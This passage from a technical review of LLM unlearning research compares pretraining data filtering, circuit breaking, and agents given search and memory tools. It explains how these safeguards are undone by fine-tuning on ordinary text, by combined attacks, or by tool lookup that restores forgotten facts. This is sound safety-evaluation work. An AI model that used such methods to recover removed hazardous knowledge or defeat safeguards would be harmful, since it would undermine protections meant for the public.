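The repair still helps, but much less than in the main test. The repaired RMU model drops from 99 per cent to 61 per cent when the answer is inside a longer paragraph. It isn't clear how much of this drop unlearning caused, because Peng and colleagues don't report how the original model did on these harder prompts. A model with two billion parameters might struggle with them even without unlearning.

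The results with false answers bear on whether leftover knowledge helps a model recognise the right result among several, which the relearning tests left open. A model with no information about an invented author has no obvious basis for preferring the true answer to a false one of the same form. Picking at random from one true and five false answers would make it right 17 per cent of the time. The repaired UNDIAL model was right 82 per cent of the time, the NPO model 62 and the RMU model 35. Without any text, the same models had answered 36, 26 and 3 per cent of the questions correctly, so the models that still recalled more also chose better.

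Direct recall alone doesn't explain these scores. If the UNDIAL model had answered 36 per cent of questions from memory and guessed on the rest, it would have reached only about 46 per cent. The model may have kept some knowledge that was too weak to produce an answer unaided but strong enough to pick it out from a list. But the true answer may also have come first in the prompt, which would reveal it, and training with the new term had used these same texts. Peng and colleagues did not include a model never trained on the authors as a control, which would settle this.

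### Models that never learned the material

*Deep Ignorance* does test models that never learned the material, though on a different subject. Researchers from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed material related to hazardous biology (a method called pretraining data filtering). The models were otherwise identical, so differences between them come from the data.

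The filter first checked each document against a list of about 6,000 technical terms, which another language model had extracted from some 24,000 scientific papers. Any document with at least two of these terms then went to a small classifier, which predicted whether it was about the unwanted subject. Most documents never reached the classifier, so filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used in training.

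The researchers compared a stronger and a weaker filter. The stronger one skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the list had flagged, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training phase and 9 per cent in a shorter final phase. The weaker one used the classifier in the final phase and dropped 5 per cent of the documents in that phase. The researchers deliberately made both filters broad to avoid missing anything, so both removed a lot of harmless text. The filtered models still did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, although the stronger filter slightly lowered scores on one benchmark of general knowledge.

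The evidence of missing knowledge is stronger for the filtered models than for most unlearned models. The multiple-choice questions in WMDP's biology section are partly guessable, since always picking the longest option gets 46 per cent right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version of the test, the filtered models scored each option without seeing the others and did no better than chance. Training them on 300 million tokens of relevant papers, over 10,000 steps, raised their scores but left them below the unfiltered model, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

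To test how well a model uses text supplied in the prompt, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be answerable by an expert without the abstract, and hard for a layperson without it but trivial with it. The model being tested saw only the question in the closed-book version, and both the question and the abstract in the open-book version.

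In a blog post about *Deep Ignorance*, the developers report that the filtered model scored close to chance in the closed-book test and only slightly below the unfiltered model in the open-book test, where both had the abstract. They suggest that the best performance may come from combining knowledge in the weights with knowledge in the prompt, and the chain predicts the same. Suppose both models use the abstract correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the unfiltered model also knows half of the answers. The unfiltered model then scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.95$, and the filtered one scores 0.90. The filtered model may also have read the abstract slightly less well because its training data contained fewer of the technical terms.

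The result confirms the argument of *UnUnlearning* for facts that the prompt states outright, but it is weaker evidence for concepts that the model has to work out from a description. In the open-book test, the model had to find a statement in a short abstract and match it to an answer option. That is very different from explaining a difficult procedure to someone who can't follow it. The developers compare the test to retrieval-augmented generation with perfect retrieval, since the text contains no irrelevant or conflicting information.

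### Circuit breaking

The researchers then added a safeguard that does affect reading. Circuit breaking trains small additional matrices, of the LoRA type described earlier, at six of the model's layers. For each of these layers, one can write the loss roughly as

$$L_{\text{CB}} = \mathbb{E}_F\left[\max\left(0, \cos(h_\theta(x), h_{\text{ref}}(x))\right)\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_R\left\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\right\|$$

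where $h_\theta(x)$ and $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ are the activations of the new and the original model for the same input. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For text on the unwanted topic, training turns the activations until they have nothing in common with the original ones. For harmless text, the second term keeps them where they were. RMU is similar, but pushes the activations toward a fixed target.

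Some models also received latent adversarial training. At each training step, the researchers searched for small changes to the model's activations that would make it produce the unwanted content, then trained it to resist those changes. Models with and without this training performed about equally well overall.

With either version of circuit breaking added, the filtered models mostly failed the open-book questions, even though the abstract contained the answer. Filtering keeps the knowledge out of the weights but barely affects the models' ability to use it when it is in the prompt. Circuit breaking blocks that ability but is easy to undo. It soon stopped working when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text with no hazardous content, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. None of the defences they tested withstood combined attacks.

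Together with the results for RMU, this suggests that lookup depends on whether a method interferes with the way the model processes the topic. Missing knowledge alone does little to stop a model from reading a fact in its prompt. This also explains how two models with equally low direct recall can behave so differently. Gemma with RMU recalled almost nothing before or after the repair, but after the repair it could read the prompt, much like a filtered model.

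### Later work on filtering

Nobody seems to have repeated the open-book test on a model with stricter filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters by filtering individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. With whole-document filtering, the factor was only about 30. The paper cites *Deep Ignorance* on supplied text and reports no open-book test among its main results.

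One of their observations suggests that such strict filtering could harm reading comprehension. When a question contained medical terms, the filtered models repeated them but almost always used them wrongly. One model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. These prompts didn't contain the answers, so they don't show what the models would have done with a good source. But a model that doesn't know what a cyst is may have trouble understanding a text about cysts. *Deep Ignorance* removed a narrower subject and left the models with much of their knowledge of ordinary biology, which may be why they could still understand the abstracts.

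It would be useful to compare Rathi and Radford's two ways of filtering on an open-book test. In one, the medical words stay in the training text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them. A model trained the first way might still learn something about what medical words mean, because they help it predict the ordinary words that follow. If so, it should do better on the test than a model trained the second way.

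Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with unlearning during pretraining. They first removed the documents with the most medical content from the training data, up to 20 per cent of all tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. Restoring the medical knowledge of their largest model, which has about a billion parameters, required 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Adding RMU after filtering raised the amount by only about half.

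Glarou and Jaggi measured how well their models predict medical text and correct answers, and how much training restores this ability, but not how well the models use a text supplied in the prompt. Existing results don't settle how the models would do on such a test. After gradient ascent, the models that Peng and colleagues tested could no longer use the forgotten facts when the prompt contained them. In DETER, however, ordinary training continues after each step of gradient ascent and might restore this ability.

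Larger models learn more from each example, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether they need more extensive filtering as an unresolved question. Rathi and Radford worry that a large enough model might learn a filtered skill from a few examples supplied by a search tool. If they are right, the open-book results for a 6.9-billion-parameter model understate what a much larger filtered model could do with the same texts.

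### Is blocked reading control or damage?

Even if we want a model to ignore certain texts, it matters how it does so. With RMU, the failure to read looks like damage. RMU's developers designed it to remove knowledge, yet the model also answers a harmless question about a novelist with gibberish. Peng and colleagues fixed most of the problem without restoring the knowledge, so forgetting did not require blocked reading.

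Circuit breaking is harder to classify because it is meant to make the model fail on a topic. *Deep Ignorance* describes circuit breakers as "trained to break the model" when it starts to process biological risks. This is control in the sense that a developer chose the topic and the model fails on it. But the model fails regardless of who is asking or why, and it may do so in the middle of a task with no explanation to the user.

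It is largely unknown whether the block is precise enough to leave related subjects alone. Unlearned and circuit-broken models do well on general tests, but those tests mostly measure what a model knows, or how well it reads about everyday subjects. Neither Peng and colleagues nor *Deep Ignorance* reports whether the models can still read a supplied text on a related subject, such as another invented author or an ordinary paper on cell biology. A safeguard against hazardous biology might also stop a model from reading an ordinary textbook, and the usual tests might not reveal it.

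A refusal would be preferable to gibberish. Rathi and Radford show that a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows little about. They trained their filtered models to decline medical questions and answer others. The model that had never seen medical words refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. The model with whole documents filtered out refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

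Rathi and Radford suspect that the first model simply learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Their filtered models support this, because they could separate medical from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. So the earlier point that a model can't withhold what it has never encountered may not apply to a whole field, which a model might withhold because the field is unfamiliar. That wouldn't work for a single fact such as Stephen King's birthplace, which is stated in ordinary words. The researchers tested refusals only on questions, so a model that declines a medical question might still answer it if the prompt includes an article with the answer.

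*Deep Ignorance* suggests that a provider running its own model filter hazardous material out of the training data, keep it in a separate database, and let the model search that database only for trusted users. Because the model can still use what it reads, it could draw on the material for a vaccine researcher but not for a stranger. This doesn't help with openly released weights, because anyone can give the model the missing text.

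## Experiments with agents that can search

When a researcher puts the forgotten fact in the prompt, the model only has to read it. An agent must also decide to search, write a query that works and find the answer among the results. Two teams gave unlearned models search tools in 2026. Chen and colleagues found that the tools brought back much of what unlearning had removed, while Lin and colleagues found that a search tool lowered scores on forgotten facts. The difference seems to come mostly from how well the search tools worked, rather than how well the models forgot.

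### Famous people and Harry Potter

Chen and colleagues ran three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, in Qwen-Agent, a program that carries out a model's tool calls. For RWKU they used the first 100 famous people. The agents had web search, page readers, a Wikipedia search and other tools. To make the results depend less on a changing web, the agents also had two local databases, one with summaries about famous people and one with passages from the Harry Potter books. These databases make lookup easier, since one good query would probably find most of the answers.

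Each agent had instructions to "Use tools when you are unsure" and to give only a short final answer after a tool result. The models without tools also had to answer briefly, which limits the advantage that ROUGE-L recall gives to long replies.

On Qwen-3-4B, NPO lowered the RWKU forget score from 57.7 to 44.6. With tools, the unlearned model scored 68.6, a rise of 24 points. But tools also raised the original model's score, from 57.7 to 74.6. The original model had forgotten nothing, so its 16.9 extra points came largely from facts it couldn't state without tools. Much of the unlearned model's gain must also come from such facts.

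It is therefore more informative to ask how much of the effect of unlearning is left once both models have tools. The surviving share is the drop that unlearning causes with tools on, divided by the drop it causes with tools off. For NPO on Qwen-3-4B it is

$$\frac{74.6 - 68.6}{57.7 - 44.6} = \frac{6.0}{13.1} \approx 0.46$$

The share would be 0 if tools completely cancelled the effect of unlearning, and 1 if unlearning lowered the agent's score by as many points as it lowered the score of the model alone. Chen and colleagues don't report this share, but it follows from their scores. Each pair of scores in the table gives the original model first and the unlearned one second.

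| Test | Tools off | Tools on | Surviving share | Share expected if only recall changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B, NPO | 57.7 → 44.6 | 74.6 → 68.6 | 46% | 60% |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B, refusal tuning | 57.7 → 42.9 | 74.6 → 67.5 | 48% | 60% |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B, gradient ascent | 57.7 → 45.8 | 74.6 → 61.1 | 113% | 60% |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B, DPO | 57.7 → 51.1 | 74.6 → 67.1 | 114% | 60% |
| RWKU, Qwen-2.5-7B, NPO | 49.3 → 35.1 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 42% | 64% |
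| RWKU, Qwen-3-8B, NPO | 58.2 → 28.3 | 86.7 → 86.0 | 2% | 32% |
| MUSE Books, Qwen-3-4B, NPO | 37.9 → 9.7 | 43.3 → 29.8 | 48% | 91% |
| MUSE Books, Qwen-2.5-7B, NPO | 17.7 → 10.0 | 34.9 → 32.9 | 26% | 79% |

The last column comes from the chain introduced earlier. If unlearning lowers recall from $r_0$ to $r_1$ and leaves searching and reading alone, the share is

$$\frac{(r_0 - r_1)(1 - sfu)}{r_0 - r_1} = 1 - sfu$$

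In that case the share depends only on how well lookup works, not on how much the model forgot. The original model's two scores give an estimate of the share if they are treated as percentages of correct answers. For Qwen-3-4B on RWKU, the estimate is (100 − 74.6)/(100 − 57.7), or 60 per cent.

NPO's share is below the expected value in all five tests, probably because the unlearned models searched more than the original ones, as Chen and colleagues generally observed. Gradient ascent and DPO have shares above 100 per cent, which can't happen if only recall changed, because $sfu$ can't be negative. Either these methods also made the models worse at looking up the forgotten facts, or the excess is noise.

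Chen and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these scores, which may be noisy. If the drop with tools on were off by up to 5 points in either direction, the share for NPO on Qwen-3-4B could be anywhere from 8 to 84 per cent. The result for Qwen-3-8B is more reliable because unlearning had a much larger effect to begin with (29.9 points). With the same error, its share would stay below 20 per cent.

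### What the averages hide

Unlearning affects the three types of RWKU question very differently. The next table shows how many points Qwen-3-4B lost on each type after unlearning, first with tools off and then on. A negative number means the unlearned model scored higher than the original.

| Method | Fill in the blank | Plain questions | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 19.2 → 14.3 | 27.7 → 1.5 | 6.1 → 4.2 |
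| Refusal tuning | 0.2 → −10.7 | 19.3 → 38.1 | 19.2 → 4.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 → 25.1 | 17.1 → 40.0 | 6.0 → −0.1 |
| DPO | 14.2 → 1.8 | −1.7 → 5.0 | 6.0 → 8.6 |

On plain questions, tools almost completely cancelled the effect of NPO. They helped little after refusal tuning, where the refusal-tuned model's score rose only from 35.9 to 41.7, while the original model's rose from 55.2 to 79.8. Refusal tuning trains the model to decline questions, and it apparently kept declining them when it ran as an agent. This didn't carry over to fill-in-the-blank sentences, on which the refusal-tuned agent did better than the original one.

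Gradient ascent's high overall share also comes from plain questions. The problem affected mainly the forgotten people. On neighbouring facts that the model should keep, the agent scored 64.4 after gradient ascent and 63.8 before. General damage was a possible explanation because the models that Peng and colleagues unlearned with gradient ascent could hardly use a text in the prompt. The scores don't show whether the agent failed to search or ignored what it found.

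General damage to the model explains one of the MUSE results better than forgetting does. With tools, Qwen-3-4B scored 13.5 points lower after NPO on the part of the books it should forget and 11.1 points lower on the part it should remember. So most of the 48 per cent that "survived" there may be lost ability. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the score for the part it should remember didn't fall, and only 2 points of forgetting were left.

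The near-zero share on Qwen-3-8B comes from large effects in opposite directions that roughly cancel. With tools, the unlearned model scored higher than the original on fill-in-the-blank sentences (87.5 against 69.6) and plain questions (92.9 against 67.9), but lower on adversarial prompts (81.9 against 95.7). Unlearning can't have added knowledge about these people, so the gains must come from lookup. The original model may be answering incorrectly from partial memory without searching, while the unlearned model searches and gets the answer right.

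### The agent format and the tools

Running a model as an agent changes its prompt and output format, which could help it recall some forgotten facts even without search. To test this, Chen and colleagues ran Qwen-3-4B as an agent with all tools disabled.

| Model | No agent | Agent, tools disabled | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7 | 62.2 | 74.6 |
| After NPO | 44.6 | 45.8 | 68.6 |

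After NPO, the format added 1.2 points and the tools another 22.8, which is good evidence that most of the rise depends on having tools. The format added more to the original model's score (4.5 points), so holding it constant gives a cleaner comparison. In that comparison, unlearning lowered the score by 16.4 points without tools and by 6.0 with them, so 37 per cent of the drop remains with tools, rather than 46 per cent.

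The 22.8 points are still not all due to lookup. Writing a search phrase or reading a result might prompt the model to recall something, and an agent without tools does neither. This seems to have happened with the question about Stephen King's birthplace, where the agent answered Portland, Maine, from "general knowledge" after a fruitless search. The question mentions only "King", so the search may have helped the agent work out who was meant, but the birthplace itself came from the weights.

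ROUGE-L gives this answer a full score, as it would if the agent had copied Portland from Wikipedia. But this case isn't evidence that search can recover a forgotten fact, because the model hadn't forgotten it.

The paper's other worked examples don't establish that an agent looked up a forgotten fact either. That would require an original model that knew the answer, an unlearned model that didn't, and a search result that supplied it. The original model failed without tools on the questions about *Different Seasons* (a collection of King's novellas) and gillyweed, and it also failed on the Lovecraft question. Chen and colleagues don't give the original model's unaided answers for the remaining two examples, about the birthplace and King's nickname "King of Horror". Their program recorded every tool output, so they could count how many of the agents' correct answers had first appeared in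 one.

The agent's score also depends on how often it searches. After NPO, the Qwen-3-4B agent used a tool on 76.6 per cent of the forget questions and scored 68.6. When Chen and colleagues told it to retrieve before answering, it used a tool on every question and scored 89.9. They didn't run the original model with this instruction, so the surviving share can't be computed.

Comparing the two scores suggests that the agent skipped the search on many questions where it would have helped. If we treat the scores as probabilities and take recall as 0.446, the forced-search score implies that $f \cdot u$ is about 0.82. An agent that chose at random which 76.6 per cent of questions to search on should then have scored about 79, but this agent scored 10 points less. "Use tools when you are unsure" is a weak instruction for a model that NPO has trained into giving fluent false answers.

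The choice of search tool mattered less. When Chen and colleagues swapped several tools for others of the same kind, such as a different web search service, the NPO agent's score fell only from 68.6 to 64.0.

### Invented authors, with memory and search

Lin and colleagues call their test AUBench (Agent Unlearning Benchmark). They took Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B models trained on TOFU and used gradient difference, KL minimisation or NPO to make them forget 5 per cent of the dataset's authors (ten people and 200 questions). They then tested the six unlearned models alone, with a memory, with a search tool, and with both.

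The memory is Mem0, software that stores short records and automatically adds the most relevant ones to the prompt for each question. The search tool works offline on a fixed collection of author profiles, and the model has to call it. Each table cell gives token F1 on forgotten authors and then on the other 190.

| Model and method | Alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
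| Llama, gradient difference | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| Llama, KL minimisation | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| Llama, NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| Qwen, KL minimisation | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
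| Qwen, NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

Memory raised the forget score in five of the six cases. Search lowered it in all six, from 29.7 to 12.9 on average. The average score on the other authors also fell, from 34.9 to 17.3, so the lower forget score doesn't mean that search helped the models to forget. Lin and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

Part of the fall in scores with search occurred because the Qwen models returned nothing for 25 to 58 per cent of the forget questions, and an empty answer scores zero. Excluding empty answers, Qwen with KL minimisation scored about 19.7 with search, slightly more than the 16.8 it scored without search. Qwen with gradient difference still scored only about 10 with search, half its score without it.

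Llama gave no empty answers with the search tool, so its scores fell for a different reason. Lin and colleagues suggest that unlearning left the models with knowledge that conflicts with the search results. The results for the Llama model treated with KL minimisation are evidence against this. Unlearning had barely changed that model, which scored 2.0 points lower than the original on the authors it was meant to forget and 0.3 points higher on the others. Yet search halved its score even on the other authors. The original model would probably have done as badly, though Lin and colleagues didn't run either original model with memory or search.

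Without those runs, one can't compute a surviving share. Lin and colleagues also describe a reference agent built on a model trained only on the authors to be kept, but they report no results for it.

### Recoverability in the worst case

Qwen with KL minimisation had the lowest forget score of the three Qwen models when tested alone, but the highest when given both memory and search. A developer who chose between the methods by testing the models alone would have chosen the one that revealed the most with those tools.

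Lin and colleagues therefore define forgetting by the worst case. The recoverability of the forgotten knowledge from an agent $A$ is

$$\text{Rec}_f(A) = \sup_{c \in C,\; \alpha \in \mathfrak{A}} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q_f}\left[S_f\left(\tau_A(x; c, \alpha)\right)\right]$$

where $x$ is a question about the forgotten knowledge, drawn from a distribution $Q_f$. The condition $c$ is one way of running the agent, such as with memory, and $\alpha$ is a permitted strategy for prompting it or using its tools. The trajectory $\tau$ records what happens, $S_f$ scores how much of the forgotten knowledge it reveals, and sup stands for the highest value over all conditions and strategies. An agent meets the standard if its recoverability is at most a threshold $\epsilon_f$ and its usefulness on other questions has dropped by no more than $\epsilon_r$.

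Across the four conditions in the table, Qwen's worst case is 22.0 with gradient difference, 27.5 with NPO and 36.9 with KL minimisation. These are lower bounds, since an untested strategy might reveal more.

The definition averages over questions before taking the worst case over conditions, so it understates what an attacker can recover by trying several conditions. Suppose there are two questions, and the model can answer the first only from memory and the second only through search. Each condition averages 0.5, so the recoverability is 0.5, but an attacker who tries both gets both answers. Repeated sampling gives an attacker a similar advantage.

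A model that never knew the facts would also fail under this definition if a search tool could find them, because its recoverability would be high. The definition therefore tests whether a model withholds a fact rather than whether it has forgotten it. A second measure, the difference in recoverability between the unlearned agent and one never trained on the facts, would show how much the weights contribute.

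### Whether the agents could have found the facts

The two descriptions of AUBench's stores don't agree. In the section on construction, Lin and colleagues describe a search collection with 200 author records, 4,000 facts and 800 web pages, which would cover all of TOFU, including the ten forgotten authors. But in a figure caption, they say that the memory and the profiles "contain no record of the forget entity". If the caption is right, neither route could supply a forgotten fact, so the experiment doesn't test lookup of forgotten facts.

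The scores favour the caption, at least for the memory. Llama with KL minimisation is again the most useful case because it is close to the original model. Memory raised its score on the other authors by 20.8 points and lowered its score on the forgotten authors by 2.0 points. Both groups had the same kind of questions, and the model did about equally well on each group without memory, so a memory that covered both should have helped with both.

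One worked example gives mixed hints about whether the forgotten facts were available through the tools. It asks about the early life of Raven Marais, an author the model was made to forget, whose mother was a zoologist. After unlearning with NPO, Qwen didn't mention the mother on its own, but did when it had memory. Either the memory contained her profession or the model recalled it when it saw similar records. With search, the model wrote about a Simon Makoni from Harare. A search for Marais should have found any page about her, so it seems more likely that the collection had none, though the model might have written a bad query.

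If the memory held nothing about the forgotten authors, the rise from 16.8 to 30.1 for Qwen with KL minimisation needs another explanation. Retrieved records about other authors may have shown the model how such answers are usually worded, and token F1 gives credit for matching words even when the fact is wrong. KL minimisation had badly damaged this model, which scored only 19.1 on the other authors without memory, so examples of normal sentences could have helped it a lot.

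Search can't explain the further rise to 36.9 in the full agent, which called the search tool on only 0.5 per cent of the forget questions. The full agent differs from the version with memory alone mainly in that its prompt also described the tool. That change should have been irrelevant, but the full agent scored 6.8 points higher on forgotten authors and 14.2 higher on the others. Differences of that size between conditions are therefore weak evidence of where the information came from.

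### Why the two results differ

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, tools also improved scores on facts that the models were supposed to keep. For the original Qwen-3-4B, the score on neighbouring facts rose from 52.7 to 63.8. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, search lowered scores on such facts. The two papers' results therefore differ on the facts to be kept as well as the forgotten ones.

Giving a model a search tool can lower its score. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that answer questions by following citations between scientific papers. Four of the 19 models scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. One of them, Gemma-4-26B, used up its allowance of text, turns or tool calls before answering in 44 per cent of its runs. The test counts these runs as wrong.

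Search results can also lead a model to abandon an answer it remembers correctly. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on difficult questions from an existing search benchmark. Without tools, the models answered an average of 26.1 per cent correctly within four attempts. With a search tool from which every document supporting the answer had been removed, they answered only 6.2 per cent correctly. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) reports the same effect on science questions, where some models dropped a correct answer after retrieval supplied misleading text.

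This could explain the fall in AUBench's forget scores if the search collection lacked the forgotten authors. It doesn't explain the scores for the other authors as well, because the collection presumably contained their profiles. Scoring may partly explain those, since a model loses token F1 points when it finds the right fact but words it differently from TOFU's full-sentence reference answer. Wording matters less in the tests by Chen and colleagues, where the reference answers are mostly short.

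The studies also differed in which weights they trained during unlearning. For RWKU, Chen and colleagues trained small LoRA matrices attached to part of each layer. Lin and colleagues trained all the weights by default, which leaves more room to damage the ability to use tools. Their Llama model called the search tool on 96 per cent of forget questions after KL minimisation or gradient difference, but on only 41.5 per cent after NPO. The rate after NPO was similarly low for questions about authors the model should have remembered, so the model had become less likely to search for anything.

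### A design that separates recall from lookup

Three models would be enough: the original, the unlearned one and the never-trained control proposed earlier. Each would run as an agent both with and without its tools. The original model's results would show how much tools add when nothing has been forgotten, and the never-trained model's results would show how well an agent can do using only lookup and guessing.

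These runs still don't show where an individual answer came from, but runs that use documents with altered facts can. Suppose the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, but every page in the search collection lists her genre as science fiction. An agent that answers "science fiction" has read it there, while one that answers "historical fiction" has recalled or guessed it.

The method goes back to *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), in which researchers replaced the answer in a passage and asked a trained model the question again. The model gave the answer it had learned instead of the one in the passage in up to 20 per cent of cases on one dataset and up to 75 per cent on another. The models tested are old, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

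Let $m$ be how often a model gives the true fact when all the documents contain the altered one. The share of recall that remains in the agent is then

$$R_{\text{tools}} = \frac{m_{\text{unlearned}} - m_{\text{never trained}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{never trained}}}$$

Skow and colleagues apply the same correction for guessing to models without tools. The table shows what different outcomes would look like, and all its numbers are invented.

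| Model | True fact, tools off | True fact, altered documents | Altered fact, altered documents | Remaining recall in the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 22% | 70% | 1 |
| Never trained | 5% | 2% | 85% | 0 |
| Unlearned, fact gone | 8% | 3% | 84% | 0.05 |
| Unlearned, fact suppressed | 8% | 15% | 70% | 0.65 |
| Unlearned, reading damaged | 3% | 2% | 30% | 0 |

The three unlearned models look similar with tools off. When given altered documents, the first behaves almost like the never-trained model, while the second shows that it has kept much of what it seemed to have forgotten. The third can neither recall the facts nor look things up, as Peng and colleagues found after RMU.

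Altering documents can itself make models less accurate. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles with invented ones, under rules that kept the text consistent (for instance, the injured and the dead still add up to the casualties). All nine models they tested did worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed. But the models rarely gave the real-world answer, so most of these errors weren't simple recall. To show that a model remembers, a wrong answer about an altered document therefore has to be the particular answer that the model once learned.

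Altered documents would also miss cases like King's birthplace, in which the agent answers from memory after a search finds nothing. Catching those also requires the run suggested earlier, in which every search returns only irrelevant pages. The original model has to do this run too. *LiveBrowseComp* shows that useless search results can suppress recall, so a low score from the unlearned agent wouldn't by itself show that the model had forgotten the fact.

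The trajectories can then show which step failed. For each question, researchers should record whether the agent searched, whether a tool output contained the answer and whether the final reply was correct, which gives $s$, $f$ and $u$ separately. Park and colleagues score their agents this way and find that some models locate the right papers but draw the wrong answer from them, while others have the opposite problem. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares agents on 366 questions where some had retrieved the key evidence and others hadn't. Agents with the evidence were right 73.8 per cent of the time, and those without it 2.2 per cent. On questions like those, almost every correct answer depends on lookup. On RWKU, agents without the evidence would be right much more often, because models can answer many questions about famous people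 from memory.

The researchers in that study acknowledge that retrieval logs can't show whether leftover knowledge helped an agent write its query. The effect could be large, since more than half of the agents' queries in *LiveBrowseComp* used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. The never-trained agent is the control for this effect.

The number of people the questions cover matters more than the number of questions, because questions about the same person aren't independent. Lin and colleagues give confidence intervals only for the models without memory or tools, and they compute them by resampling the 200 questions, although these cover just ten authors. Tighidet and colleagues resample whole documents to avoid this problem. If the effect of unlearning varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, testing ten people gives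 a margin of error of about 12 points, and reducing it to 3 takes about 170 people. TOFU and RWKU each cover 200 people, which is enough.

Building a model that never read about a famous person such as Stephen King would be expensive. Researchers could still use altered documents by changing King's birthplace throughout the local database that Chen and colleagues built, switching off the web tools and comparing only the original and unlearned models. For AUBench, they could start with a smaller step, checking whether the ten forgotten authors are in the stores and then running the two original models with the same memory and search tool.

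## Attempts to extend forgetting to search and stored memory

Chen and colleagues measured how much forgotten knowledge search restores, and also tried to prevent this. The provider in their scenario can't control which tools other people attach to the model, so the fix has to be in the model's weights. After ordinary unlearning, they add a second stage of training in which the model acts as an agent and loses reward for finding or revealing the forgotten facts.

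### Training an agent not to recover a fact

The second stage starts from the unlearned model and repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a question in a simulated environment with tools such as web search, database lookup and code execution.
2. It attempts the question four times with random sampling, which produces four trajectories.
3. A judge, which is another language model with fixed weights (Qwen-2.5-7B), reads each trajectory and the correct answer and gives the trajectory a score.
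4. Training makes trajectories that scored above the average of the four more likely, and the others less likely.

For questions about forgotten facts, the judge uses this scale:

| Score | What happened |
|---|---|
| +1.0 | The model refused or gave an uninformative reply |
| +0.3 | The reply was ambiguous and did not clearly reveal the answer |
| −0.5 | The model went looking for the answer, but the answer never appeared |
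| −1.0 | Information about the target appeared somewhere in the trajectory |
| −2.0 | The final reply stated or paraphrased the answer |

A model that finds the answer but doesn't reveal it therefore still loses a point. For facts that the model should keep, scores range from +1 for a correct, helpful answer to −1 for a needless refusal or a serious fabrication. Training also includes 80 tasks with unrelated tools, such as a calendar, so that the model doesn't stop using tools.

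The training algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns the scores $R$ into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a question about Stephen King's birthplace. In the first, it declines to answer (+1). In the second, it searches without success and asks for clarification (−0.5). In the third, it finds Portland but withholds it (−1), and in the fourth, it answers "Portland" (−2). The mean is −0.625 and the sample standard deviation is 1.25, so the advantages are 1.3, 0.1, −0.3 and −1.1. The second attempt becomes slightly more likely despite its negative score, because the average score was lower.

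If all four attempts reveal the answer, they all score −2, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. To avoid this on RWKU, Chen and colleagues try to include at least two safe replies, such as "I do not know", and at least two attempts without tools in each group. This part of the method resembles refusal tuning.

The full loss is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\right)\right] + \beta\,\text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_1}\right)$$

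where $\rho_i$ is the trajectory's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Clipping limits each update. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, for example, the loss stops rewarding a good trajectory once it has become 20 per cent more likely. The last term keeps the model close to the first-stage model $\pi_{\theta_1}$, which protects both its general abilities and the forgetting it has already done. Peng and colleagues use a similar KL term for the opposite purpose, to preserve the model's ability to read a forgotten fact from its prompt.

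### How much the second stage helped

The table shows scores for agents with tools when the first stage uses NPO. Lower scores are better for forgotten facts, and higher scores are better for kept ones.

| Test | Forgotten facts, before and after the second stage | Kept facts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | 68.6 → 47.5 | 60.6 → 55.8 |
| RWKU, Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.7 → 41.5 | 77.2 → 71.1 |
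| RWKU, Qwen-3-8B | 86.0 → 33.8 | 80.7 → 85.7 |
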